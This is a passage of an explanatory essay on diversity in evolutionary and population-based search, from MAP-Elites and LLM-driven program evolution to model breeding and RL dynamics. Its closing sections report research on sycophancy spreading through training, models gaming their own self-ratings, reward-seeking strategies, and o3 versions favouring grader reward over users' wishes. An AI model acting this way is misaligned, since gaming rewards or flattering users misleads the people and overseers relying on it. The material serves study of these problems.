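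In both the MAP-Elites grid and the diffusion model, each member competes only locally. A member's neighbours in the diffusion model are whichever members occupy nearby sites, so they may all behave alike, whereas MAP-Elites places each member according to its behaviour. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) point out that quality-diversity search differs in two ways from methods that look for several peaks at once. It usually works with behaviour instead of genotypes, and it tries to fill every cell, including those that contain no peak.

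Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid's dimensions were the total cost of a network's connections and its modularity, meaning how far it divides into separate parts. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid and found better networks in it than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling.

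MAP-Elites also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm was designed only to find that. Mouret and Clune think this is because the problem is deceptive. They described their data as preliminary, but the idea now has theoretical support. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Qian and others that, on two hard optimization problems, MAP-Elites finds good approximate solutions in a reasonable time, while the (μ+1) algorithm may need exponentially long.

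The family trees help to explain the result. Most networks in the grid had parents from nearby cells, but their earlier ancestors often came from many different regions. A mediocre network in one cell could therefore be the ancestor of an excellent one elsewhere. But a full grid does not guarantee diverse ancestry, because the rule allows the descendants of one early solution to occupy every cell.

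### Who chooses the dimensions?

In most quality-diversity algorithms that sort solutions into cells, a person chooses the dimensions used for sorting. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes the dimensions as the choice of expert users. This choice determines what the algorithm can preserve, because it keeps only one of any two solutions in the same cell, however much they differ in other ways.

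On TwoMax, MAP-Elites can keep both all zeros and all ones if the grid has one cell for each possible number of ones. If the grid instead has one cell for each possible score, the two solutions share a cell because their scores are equal, and the algorithm keeps whichever it finds first. Coverage could reach 100% with either grid, so a full grid is not evidence that its dimensions were well chosen.

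The same problem arises with evolved programs. *DEI* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve Core War programs, with the two dimensions Kumar and colleagues used. One is a program's length multiplied by its average survival time, and the other is the share of memory it touches. Two programs that match on both compete for one cell, even if they defeat entirely different opponents. The grid therefore preserves variety in how programs use time and memory, but not necessarily in which opponents they beat.

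Adding more dimensions makes such losses less likely, but the number of cells grows quickly. With ten intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and six give a million. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative that fixes the number of cells in advance and divides the space of behaviours into that many regions. This keeps the archive small, but each region covers a wider range of behaviours.

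Quality-diversity search has grown rapidly despite these difficulties. Qin and colleagues counted 716 publications from 2015 to 2024, more than half from the last three years of that period. Applications now include robotics, game design, scheduling and collections of software tests, and some systems in which a language model writes the candidates also use MAP-Elites. Choosing the dimensions remains an open problem. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) says the main difficulty in designing its kind of algorithm is choosing the dimensions, performance measure and condition for success together. Its method samples many possible choices instead of relying on an expert.

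Noise is another problem, because most of these algorithms treat a single measurement as exact. If 100 equally good solutions land in one cell and each measurement has a normally distributed error, the survivor is the one whose score was overestimated the most, on average by about 2.5 standard deviations. An error in measuring behaviour can also put a solution in the wrong cell. Measuring each solution several times reduces both errors but takes more computation.

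Some newer methods learn the dimensions from data. AURORA compresses a robot's sensor readings into a few numbers and uses those as the grid's dimensions. Another method learns the dimensions from people's judgements of which behaviours look different. Qin and colleagues warn that learned dimensions may reflect noise or superficial variation and miss small differences that matter for the task. Learned dimensions are also hard to interpret, so a user may not be able to tell what kind of diversity the algorithm is preserving.

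## Do islands and archives help when a language model writes the candidates?

Mutation in a classical evolutionary algorithm is random, and most random changes to source code produce a program that doesn't run. A language model has learned from large amounts of working code, so its rewrites are far more likely to run and to make sense. However, each candidate requires a call to the model, so a search may score only a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, compared with the 50,000 or so that Whitley and colleagues needed for Rastrigin's function.

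Systems of this kind repeat a simple loop:

1. Pick a parent from the programs scored so far.
2. Put it in a prompt, the text that the model reads, along with a description of the problem and often a few other good programs as examples.
3. Have the model write one or more new versions.
4. Run each version and score it with an evaluator, which is usually an ordinary program.
5. Store the new programs with their scores.

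Islands and archives are parts of the harness, the rules for choosing parents, examples and survivors. The evidence that they help is mixed. They appear to help when the final result needs several different programs, and in at least one game where simpler searches get stuck. But in the largest comparison so far, no harness reliably beat always rewriting the current best program.

### From FunSearch to open systems

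FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, made this loop widely known by finding new constructions for a problem in combinatorics and new rules for packing items into bins. It keeps its programs on islands that evolve separately between resets. At each reset, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

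A reset works like an extreme form of migration in which one migrant replaces every resident. The restarted island loses all its diversity at once, while the surviving islands keep theirs. Repeated resets can eventually leave every island descended from the same original island.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can rewrite much larger programs. It combines islands with an archive modelled on MAP-Elites. Its code is not public, so outside researchers test similar ideas on open systems such as OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025.

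*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes another open system. When it refines good programs, it picks a parent with probability inversely proportional to the program's rank, so on an island with ten programs, the best has a 34% chance of being picked and the worst about 3%. When it explores, all programs are equally likely to be picked, and a model also rewrites the prompt. Exploration starts at 20% of steps and becomes more frequent when scores stop improving.

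CodeEvolve replaces ordinary crossover with "inspirations", which are other programs in the prompt whose ideas the model can work into the parent. Its islands usually form a ring and send copies of good programs to their neighbours. To make it less likely that one program takes over, an island never sends its best program, and no program migrates more than once. The typical island algorithm does send the best program.

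Each island also has its own archive. The recommended dimensions are a program's score and its running time, so programs that use entirely different methods can compete for the same cell.

Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve's archive and the pattern of links between its islands were both important for beating AlphaEvolve's score on one problem, packing 32 circles into a square. But the margin was less than 0.1%. The circles' radii added up to 2.9396 in CodeEvolve's best solution and 2.9379 in AlphaEvolve's. In a separate comparison, CodeEvolve averaged 2.9375 over three runs, slightly below AlphaEvolve's result, so whether a version beats AlphaEvolve can depend on one lucky run.

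In the same comparison, CodeEvolve had a better average than OpenEvolve on seven of nine problems, with the same model and budget. OpenEvolve also has islands and an archive, so the result does not show what either feature contributes.

### How a model's habits limit variety

A language model's training biases it toward certain styles of program, whereas random mutation has no such bias and can eventually reach any program. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated calls with similar prompts can return near-duplicates, since no call has access to what the others produced.

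Their remedy is to request several distinct programs in a single call. The number starts at five and changes separately on each island. If three calls in a row add nothing to the island's archive, the system requests two more programs per call, up to seven. If all three calls improve the archive, it requests two fewer.

Different models also tend towards different solutions to the same problem. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examines how three models tried to pack 26 circles into a square. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest, usually placed the circles in rings and adjusted the spacing. Qwen3-4B tended to use staggered rows and hexagonal patterns. GPT-OSS-20B wrote programs that searched over positions for the centres and calculated the best radii for each. The smaller models rarely found this approach, and their scores levelled off sooner.

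If a model almost never proposes the right idea, running it on ten islands helps little, because all ten searches are likely to miss that idea. Islands are more useful when the model finds a good approach in some runs but not others. Gupta and colleagues saw this on a problem about constructing a mathematical function. They ran GPT-OSS-20B 30 times from the same starting code and under the same rules, yet the final programs fell into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group. Most of the low-scoring programs changed the function in small steps, while the high-scoring ones tended to take bigger steps or start from a more jagged function.

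At least 14 of the 30 runs ended in the high-scoring group. At that rate, five independent runs have about a 96% chance of producing at least one good result. Isolated islands have the same advantage on TwoMax, and a researcher can get it just by running a search several times.

### Islands with different jobs

The strongest result in favour of islands comes from feature engineering, which turns the columns of a data table into new quantities that help a model predict. For example, the ratio of a shop's sales last week to its sales three days ago might predict demand better than either number alone.

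*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes TOPOFE, a system with five islands, each for one kind of calculation: arithmetic, group statistics, changes over time, frequencies and rankings, and transformations of a single column. The islands therefore differ by design instead of relying on chance to make them different.

An island receives help only when its best score has improved by an average of 0.01 or less over five generations. The model then reads programs from that island and from a donor island, and writes new ones that combine the two. The system chooses the donor with the highest weight w, which it updates after each transfer:

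new w = 0.7 × old w + 0.3 × improvement in score

With five islands, each donor starts with a weight of 0.25. If a transfer improves the score by 0.02, the donor's weight falls to 0.181, below the weights of untried donors. An island therefore tends to try every donor once before returning to the most useful one.

Li and Ramakrishnan removed or changed one part of the system at a time, using 29 datasets and five runs per experiment. Replacing the islands with a single population reduced performance the most. Assigning programs to islands at random reduced it less, and keeping the specialised islands but stopping all exchange between them reduced it less still.

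This suggests that specialisation matters more than separation alone. The single population also had no migration, so its result does not isolate the effect of islands. Li and Ramakrishnan show the losses only in a bar chart, which makes their size hard to judge.

The task also favours diversity. TOPOFE outputs up to five features drawn from all the islands, and it rejects any feature that closely tracks one already chosen. Five versions of the same good feature would be of little use, whereas in circle packing only the best program counts. The benefit of islands in TOPOFE may therefore not carry over to searches for a single best candidate.

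### Thirty harnesses compared

Gupta and colleagues studied searches for a single best solution, using over 3.1 million model outputs. They tested 30 harnesses on all 12 combinations of four models and three problems. The models were the three already mentioned and GPT-OSS-120B. The problems were packing 26 circles, constructing the mathematical function, and placing points in a triangle to maximize the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three of them.

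Their baseline has no islands and no archive. It takes the best program so far, has the model write several new versions, and repeats. They then turned this baseline into OpenEvolve step by step:

1. Choose parents from the top 10, 20 or 30 programs instead of only the best.
2. Sometimes choose a parent from all earlier programs.
3. Write fewer versions per parent, down to one, and take more steps.
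4. Add examples from a MAP-Elites archive to the prompt.
5. Split the search into three or four islands that exchange good programs.

Every harness had five runs and the same number of model outputs for a given model and problem. The baseline had 100 runs with each Qwen model and 30 with each GPT-OSS model.

To rank the harnesses, Gupta and colleagues calculated how often the best of each harness's five runs would beat the best of five baseline runs on at least seven of the 12 combinations. A harness no better than the baseline would average about 39%. The leading harness, which rewrites the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one 20%, reached 91%. But with 30 harnesses, some will look good by luck, and the result was far from statistically significant after a correction for this. The full OpenEvolve designs came last, at about 3%.

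That ranking uses only each harness's best run. The average scores are stronger evidence against the full designs. OpenEvolve with one island averaged lower than at least 95% of random five-run baseline samples on ten of the 12 combinations, and with several islands it did so on nine.

The table gives average scores for the three larger models.

| Problem | Model | Baseline | OpenEvolve, one island | OpenEvolve, several islands |
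|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Qwen3-4B | 0.850 | 0.703 | 0.740 |
| Circles | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.968 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| Circles | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| Triangle | Qwen3-4B | 0.321 | 0.589 | 0.116 |
| Triangle | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.830 | 0.652 | 0.892 |
| Triangle | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.774 | 0.754 | 0.694 |
| Function | Qwen3-4B | 0.946 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Function | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.938 |
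| Function | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

Islands were not the main cause of OpenEvolve's poor results. Across the twelve combinations of four models and three problems, several islands did better than one in seven, worse in four and the same in one. They helped every model on circle packing. On the triangle problem they made a large difference, helping some models and hurting others, but with five runs per harness some of that is probably luck.

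Most of the loss came earlier, when Gupta and colleagues moved from a simple harness that writes one version at a time to OpenEvolve with one island, which added the examples from the archive. This step lowered the average on eight of the nine combinations they ran with both setups. With GPT-OSS-20B on the triangle problem, for example, the average fell from 0.918 to 0.652.

A small model may perform badly when a prompt contains several programs, though this experiment did not test that explanation. In CodeEvolve, which used a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in code, adding two or three inspirations to the prompt improved results on circle packing.

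Keeping a longer list of the best programs did not reliably help either. Such a list chooses programs only by score, so near-copies of the top program can fill it, as happens on TwoMax when the only rule is a ban on duplicates.

### How much the budgets matter

Some of the significance values in this comparison overstate the evidence. When GPT-OSS-120B chose parents from the top ten programs on the triangle problem, the best score in five runs was 0.954, just above the highest score in the 30 baseline runs, 0.950. The test puts the probability of this result under the baseline at less than 1 in 100,000. But the test only resamples the 30 stored baseline runs, so any score above their maximum gets the same extreme value. If the new setup performed the same as the baseline, one of its five runs would still have the highest score of all 35 one time in seven.

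The runs were also short for a test of islands. Each had 1,600 model outputs for the Qwen models, 320 for GPT-OSS-20B and 160 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the outputs were split evenly, each of GPT-OSS-120B's four islands got about 40 programs. Assumpção and colleagues needed roughly 900 model calls to beat AlphaEvolve's score on the same 26-circle problem. In the experiments with bit strings, islands that were too small did worse than one population, so longer runs with stronger models might give a different result.

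Gupta and colleagues also found a way to benefit from variety without choosing a harness in advance. They simulated a search that starts 12 runs with randomly chosen harnesses and keeps the best five after a quarter of the run, the best two after half, and the best one after three-quarters. This takes as much computation as five full runs, and it works because early scores predict final ones fairly well.

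| Way to spend the budget of five full runs | Average score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen harness, five times | 82.49% |
| The baseline, five times | 84.35% |
| Five different harnesses, once each | 84.54% |
| Twelve starts, cut to five, two and one | 85.75% |

Like FunSearch's resets, this method stops weak branches early, but it never copies a program from one branch to another. Most of its advantage over the baseline came from the triangle problem, so the method may help little on problems where all harnesses score about the same.

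### Core War and a growing list of opponents

The evidence for archives is better in Core War, where the archive determines which programs survive and become parents instead of only supplying examples. In Kumar and colleagues' Digital Red Queen system, each run of evolution starts with one human-written opponent, and in later rounds a new program fights the earlier winners all at once.

A battle between N programs distributes N points evenly over time, and the programs still running at each moment split that moment's points equally. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A program therefore scores more by surviving and by eliminating others early.

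The list of opponents matters because a program evolved against only one opponent tends to lose to most others. In a first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written programs, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but a single evolved program could beat or tie only 28% of them on average.

When the programs instead evolved over many rounds against earlier winners, they became better at beating or tying human-written programs they had never faced, with one of the best beating 80% of them. Evolving against ten past winners instead of one also led to 77% fewer cases in which program A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

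To test the archive, Kumar and colleagues reduced the MAP-Elites grid to a single cell, so only the best program survived and became the parent of every rewrite. Performance was significantly lower than with the full grid in every round, and the gap was larger in later rounds. The one-cell version closely resembles Gupta and colleagues' baseline, which was hard to beat on the mathematical problems. A likely reason for the difference is that Core War is more deceptive, because small changes to a program can reverse the outcome of a battle and a poor program may be a step toward a good one.

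### Do independent runs end up alike?

The 96 runs of Digital Red Queen exchanged nothing, so they resemble 96 isolated islands. Even so, the winners' behaviour grew more alike, as measured by their scores against 317 human-written programs, but their code did not, as measured by text embeddings.

Isolation alone may therefore not keep a population's behaviour diverse when every island faces the same kind of selection. All the runs used the same language model and prompts, so their behaviour could have converged because the model tends to produce certain patterns, or because the game rewards one general strategy. The model's tendencies should also have made the code more alike, so the game is the more likely cause, provided that the embeddings measure the code reliably.

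Kumar and colleagues' measure of behaviour may also exaggerate the convergence. Two programs that beat the same opponent equally quickly get the same score, even if one bombards memory and the other copies itself everywhere. As programs improve, they win more of their battles clearly, so their lists of scores become more alike whatever tactics they use. Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, but this is partly because of the method. Each new program must beat all earlier winners, so adding one more opponent changes the task a great deal in the second round but very little in the twentieth.

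### Variety from different models

If one model's habits limit a search, another model may find programs that the first would miss. *DEI* tests this by running Digital Red Queen on four computers, or nodes, each with its own archive. At the end of each round, every node sends its best program to the others, which add it to their set of opponents and, if it belongs in an empty cell, to their archives.

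In the mixed group, the four nodes used GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the other groups, all four nodes used the same model. Each node made 62 model calls per round, so a group made 248, close to the 250 made by a single node working alone. The table compares the single node's archive with the groups' combined archives at the end.

| Setup | Cells filled | QD-score |
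|---|---|---|
| One node | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four nodes, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four nodes, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among four copies of one model did not increase coverage, but using different models did. This fits the idea that islands add little variety when the models generating their candidates have the same tendencies. AlphaEvolve also uses two models, one smaller and one larger, but both are from the same family.

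The QD-scores are harder to interpret. A program's score depends on its opponents, and a battle with more programs has more points to win. Nodes in a group collect opponents from one another, so the totals are comparable only if all the archives face the same opponents in the final scoring. *DEI* also reports the results inconsistently, with the same-model groups scoring highest in the caption of one chart and the mixed group scoring highest in the table.

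The quality of the best individual programs improved less clearly. For all four models, the champion from a node in the mixed group beat or tied more human-written programs than the champion from a node in a same-model group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85% in the mixed group and 82.5% in the same-model group, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, going from 54% to 70%. But nodes can add programs from other nodes to their own archives, so Haiku's champion may descend from a program that a stronger model wrote. In that case, mixing models could help the weaker ones without improving on four copies of the strongest.

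The exchanged programs provide more direct evidence. In the mixed group, 42% to 48% of the programs a node received belonged in cells that were empty in its own archive. In the same-model groups, the share was between 9% and 14% for three of the models but 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other models supplied programs that a node had not found, and mixing helped least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose copies already differed most from one another.

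## Do networks trained as a population end up behaving differently?

Networks trained separately nearly always have different weights, but they may still behave alike. In recent experiments on language models, sixty runs from one starting model produced sixty somewhat different personas, while separate runs that shared a fixed reward produced models with the same bad habit. In the Core War experiments with four nodes, four different language models filled far more of the combined archive than four copies of one model did.

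### Why distance between weights misleads

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not what it computes. A network with one input, x, and two hidden units is enough to show the consequences. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by another weight and adds the two products.

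| Network | Weights into the units | Weights out of the units | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | −1, 1 | 4, 1 | 1 | 4 | 5.1 |
| C | 1, −1 | −1, 4 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

Network B is network A with its units in the opposite order, so the two give the same output for every input. Network C is much closer to A, but if a positive output means "yes", A and C disagree on every positive input.

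Matching up the units before measuring would reduce B's distance to zero, but it would not fix the problem with C or account for another symmetry. With units of this kind, multiplying a unit's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten does not change the output. Networks with different architectures usually have no meaningful weight distance.

Comparing outputs on the same inputs is more direct, though the choice of inputs matters. A test that used only negative numbers would show no difference between A and C.

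The same caution applies to large language models. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) breaks the change in weights from this training into directions, ordered by size. Across eight models and seven training algorithms, keeping only the largest direction recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning performance.

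Two runs could therefore differ in all the other directions and still reason about equally well. Those directions may affect behaviour that the reasoning tests don't measure, such as tone or honesty.

### What makes trained networks differ

Chance alone can lead training runs to different results. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) started 60 training runs from the same small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order each time. Most of the prompts were moral dilemmas or questions about the model itself. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each prompt (16 here) and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

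Unusually, the model set its own reward by rating itself from zero to nine after each answer, without any criteria. In half the runs, the model was only asked for a rating, while in the other half it was also told that it was in training and could shape itself. Within each half, the runs differed only in their random seeds.

The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, the models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Some said they loved the universe, one kind produced strings of hyphenated words, and another called its own answer a complete draft worth ten out of ten.

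Zhong calls this a toy project, and the self-rating probably exaggerates the effect of chance. If a style happens to earn high ratings early, training makes it more common and also changes the model that gives the next ratings. A fixed external grader wouldn't drift. Some apparent differences in belief are also doubtful. Many trained models claimed to have feelings or be conscious, but many also answered "yes" to almost any question.

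Researchers can easily overlook differences between runs because they usually report only the best or average score. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) criticises this practice for reducing distinct learning histories to single numbers. Two agents with equal scores may have used different strategies.

The starting model limits which strategies a training run is likely to find. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, concluded that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours a model learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of data. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning selects among strategies present in the pretraining data, and that improving those strategies can be a secondary source of progress. Reinforcement learning doesn't always settle on one strategy, though. It can lead a network to use different strategies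 for different problems, so varied pretraining data may leave a single network with several ways of working.

A rare strategy can disappear by chance, much as a rare gene variant can under genetic drift, because training strengthens only what the model produces. If a strategy accounts for 1% of answers, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of containing it, while a strategy used 20% of the time has a 97% chance. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate such rich-get-richer effects, and argues for more attention to a model's properties before reinforcement learning begins.

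The tasks a network was previously trained on can also affect its behavior, and the effects may appear only in unfamiliar situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, then observed them in over 250 environments outside their training because agents often pursue unintended goals in new environments. Comparing agents only on their training tasks could miss this, just as we can't distinguish A from C using negative inputs.

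Models that share a base model can also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated training data, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls* describes an experiment in which researchers instructed one language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. The underlying study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, found that such transfer generally required the two models to share a starting point or have closely matched base models.

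Models from one lineage may therefore become more alike when they train on one another's outputs, even if those outputs contain no visible trace of the trait. This resembles migration between islands, although nobody copies any weights.

### Population-based training

Some training methods select among networks directly. DeepMind introduced one of these methods, population-based training, in 2017. It adjusts settings while the networks train, including the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.

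1. Start a population of networks with different random weights and settings, and train them in parallel.
2. After a fixed amount of training, score every network.
3. Replace the weights and settings of the worst networks with copies from the best.
4. Perturb the copied settings, for example by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. Continue training all the networks and return to step 2.

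This method finds good settings without completing a separate training run for each one, but the copying quickly reduces the number of lineages. Suppose there are 40 networks, copies of randomly chosen networks from the top eight replace the bottom eight in each round, and descendants of the best network always stay ahead of the rest. The best network's lineage doubles on average in each of the first three rounds, growing from one member to eight. It then holds all of the top eight places and gains eight members per round, so it fills the population after seven rounds in total.

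Lineages disappear even if the scores are pure noise. In that case, the chance that two randomly chosen networks descend from different original networks halves about every 47 rounds. Real scores fall between pure noise and perfect stability, so lineages are likely to disappear faster than they would with pure noise but more slowly than with perfectly stable scores.

A population with one surviving lineage can still contain different networks, because each copy continues to train with its own settings and random draws. Zhong's runs show how far networks with a common ancestor can diverge. But those runs trained for 600 steps without copying between them, whereas population-based training may replace a network before its behaviour changes much.

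The method also evaluates networks before they have finished learning. One learning rate may give quick gains and then stall, while another starts slowly but produces a better network in the end. Copying every few minutes could eliminate the second network before it catches up. Islands on LOLZ have the same problem if they exchange strings too early.

A designer can use the remedies developed for islands, such as copying less often and allowing only occasional migration between groups. If the 40 networks form five groups of eight and copy only within their group, five lineages can survive even after every group has lost its internal variety.

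Another option is to reward diversity directly. The designer adds a diversity bonus to the population's average score and chooses how much weight to give it. Mean pairwise difference is a risky choice of bonus, because a few tight clusters can score well on it. A determinant avoids this. For three networks whose pairwise similarities a, b and c run from zero (unrelated) to one (identical), it is

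1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

| Three networks | Mean pairwise difference (1 − similarity) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical, the third unrelated to both | 0.67 | 0 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mean favours the population with a duplicate, while the determinant gives that population no bonus. However, the similarities must be calculated from the networks' outputs. If they were calculated from raw weights, A and B would earn a bonus for being different. A large bonus can also favour behaviour that is unusual but useless, which is a known weakness of novelty search.

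### Breeding language models

Some methods mix networks as well as copying them. Evolver, the method in *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024), treats each model's weights as a list of numbers and applies differential evolution, which mutates a member by adding a scaled difference between two others. The mutations therefore shrink as the population becomes uniform, and if all members are identical, the algorithm cannot change them. *EvoMerge* (2024) proposed adding randomness to the choice of parents, to preserve diversity and because the scores are inaccurate.

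*Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a more developed system called GENOME. Its ten original parents are versions of Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, each fine-tuned on data from a different domain. The fine-tuning trains only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and evolution changes only these adapters.

GENOME creates its first population by mixing the adapters of randomly chosen pairs of experts, in random proportions. Each generation then has these steps:

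1. **Crossover.** Pick two parents with probability proportional to their scores, and average their weights in the same proportion. If the parents score 0.6 and 0.4, the child's weights are 60% from the first and 40% from the second.
2. **Mutation.** Add small random numbers to some of the weights of some models.
3. **Succession.** Adjust each model toward the best models found so far and away from the worst. Only an extended version, GENOME+, includes this step.
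4. **Selection.** Keep a fixed share of top scorers, then fill the remaining places by random draws that favour higher scores.

GENOME+ also combines the answers of the best models at the end. The evolution needs only 200 examples per task and does not calculate gradients, which are usually used to adjust a network's weights. Across 12 datasets, GENOME+ scored 10.75% higher on average than Model Swarms, an earlier method for adapting a group of language models. The largest gain over the best starting model was 54.8%, which Zhang and colleagues describe in the 2026 conference version as a relative improvement. Performance kept improving as the population grew to 40 models.

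Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation study to test what each operation contributed, and found that all of them helped. But a higher score with mutation or succession doesn't show that the operation kept the models' behaviour diverse. GENOME's goal is to raise the scores of the top models, and it doesn't reward them for differing.

Crossover by averaging tends to make the weights more alike, a problem biologists call blending inheritance. Averaging puts each child's weights between those of its parents, whereas swapping bits between strings passes on pieces of each parent intact. If every new member were an equal mixture of two parents drawn independently, the variance of the weights would halve each generation, and only about 3% would remain after five.

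GENOME loses variance more slowly than that, because parents can survive alongside their children and mutation adds new variation, but succession draws all the models toward the same leaders. As the models' weights become identical, their behaviour must too, although the spread of the weights is not a measure of behaviour.

The shared base model helps make averaging possible, because fine-tuned versions of one model still have their units in much the same order. Separately trained networks may not, and averaging them can fail. When A and B are averaged, for example, both weights into the units become zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input, even though A and B behave identically. Closely related networks are therefore the easiest to breed, which limits the variety that a breeding population can start with.

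### How a shared reward spreads the same traits

Separate networks can also become alike without copying or mixing if the same reward favours the same traits in each. One can analyse this by treating a single model's possible answers as a population. Training then acts as selection, making some answers more likely and others less likely.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the change in a trait's average level follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

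ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly an answer shows it, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term, a covariance, is positive if answers that show the trait more strongly tend to become more probable. The second term accounts for changes in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

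Suppose a model answers questions that come with a hint from the user, and the reward depends only on correctness. One training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 30% | 36% |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 10% | 8% |
| Ignores the hint, correct | 20% | 24% |
| Ignores the hint, wrong | 40% | 32% |

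Hint-following rises from 40% to 44%, an increase equal to the covariance of 0.04. The reward doesn't directly score hint-following, but most answers that follow a hint are correct. Soubki and colleagues describe this trait as hitchhiking, by analogy with genetic hitchhiking.

They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, with three runs at each setting. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update. To measure sycophancy, here the tendency to follow wrong hints, they gave the models 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints, and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

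Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Separate runs therefore didn't produce a useful mix of models that follow wrong hints and models that don't. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

That match is less impressive than it may seem, because the Price equation is true by definition and ω is known only after the update. The equation can be used to account for a change and detect it early, but not to forecast a whole run from the reward alone. Following hints also contributed to success in this experiment, since copying them is an easy way to earn reward when 90% are correct.

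### What more varied training favours

More varied training tasks may not produce more varied strategies, even though a trait that helps in one kind of task may be useless in another. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that.

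An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. In each environment, a model can use either reward-seeking reasoning or a local skill suited to that environment. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement transfers to other environments. Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts out more effective or improves faster.

Transfer becomes important when there are many environments. Suppose that practising reward-seeking in one environment brings a tenth of the benefit to every other environment, while local skills don't transfer. If 50 environments split a fixed amount of practice equally, each local skill gets a fiftieth of it. Reward-seeking gets the same direct practice in each environment, plus 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 times as much through transfer, so it improves 5.9 times as fast as a local skill.

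In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore dominate even if it is very rare at first, if training includes enough different environments. This assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. The argument isn't specific to reward-seeking. As a commenter pointed out, arithmetic also works across many environments.

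If the prediction is right, training on varied tasks could make separately trained models more alike, because each would learn the same general strategy. A developer who wants varied models therefore can't assume that varied training tasks will produce them.

The evidence from large models is suggestive but mixed. OpenAI found that, across diverse environments, o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation, beyond the task at hand, as reinforcement learning progressed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested reward-seeking more directly. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

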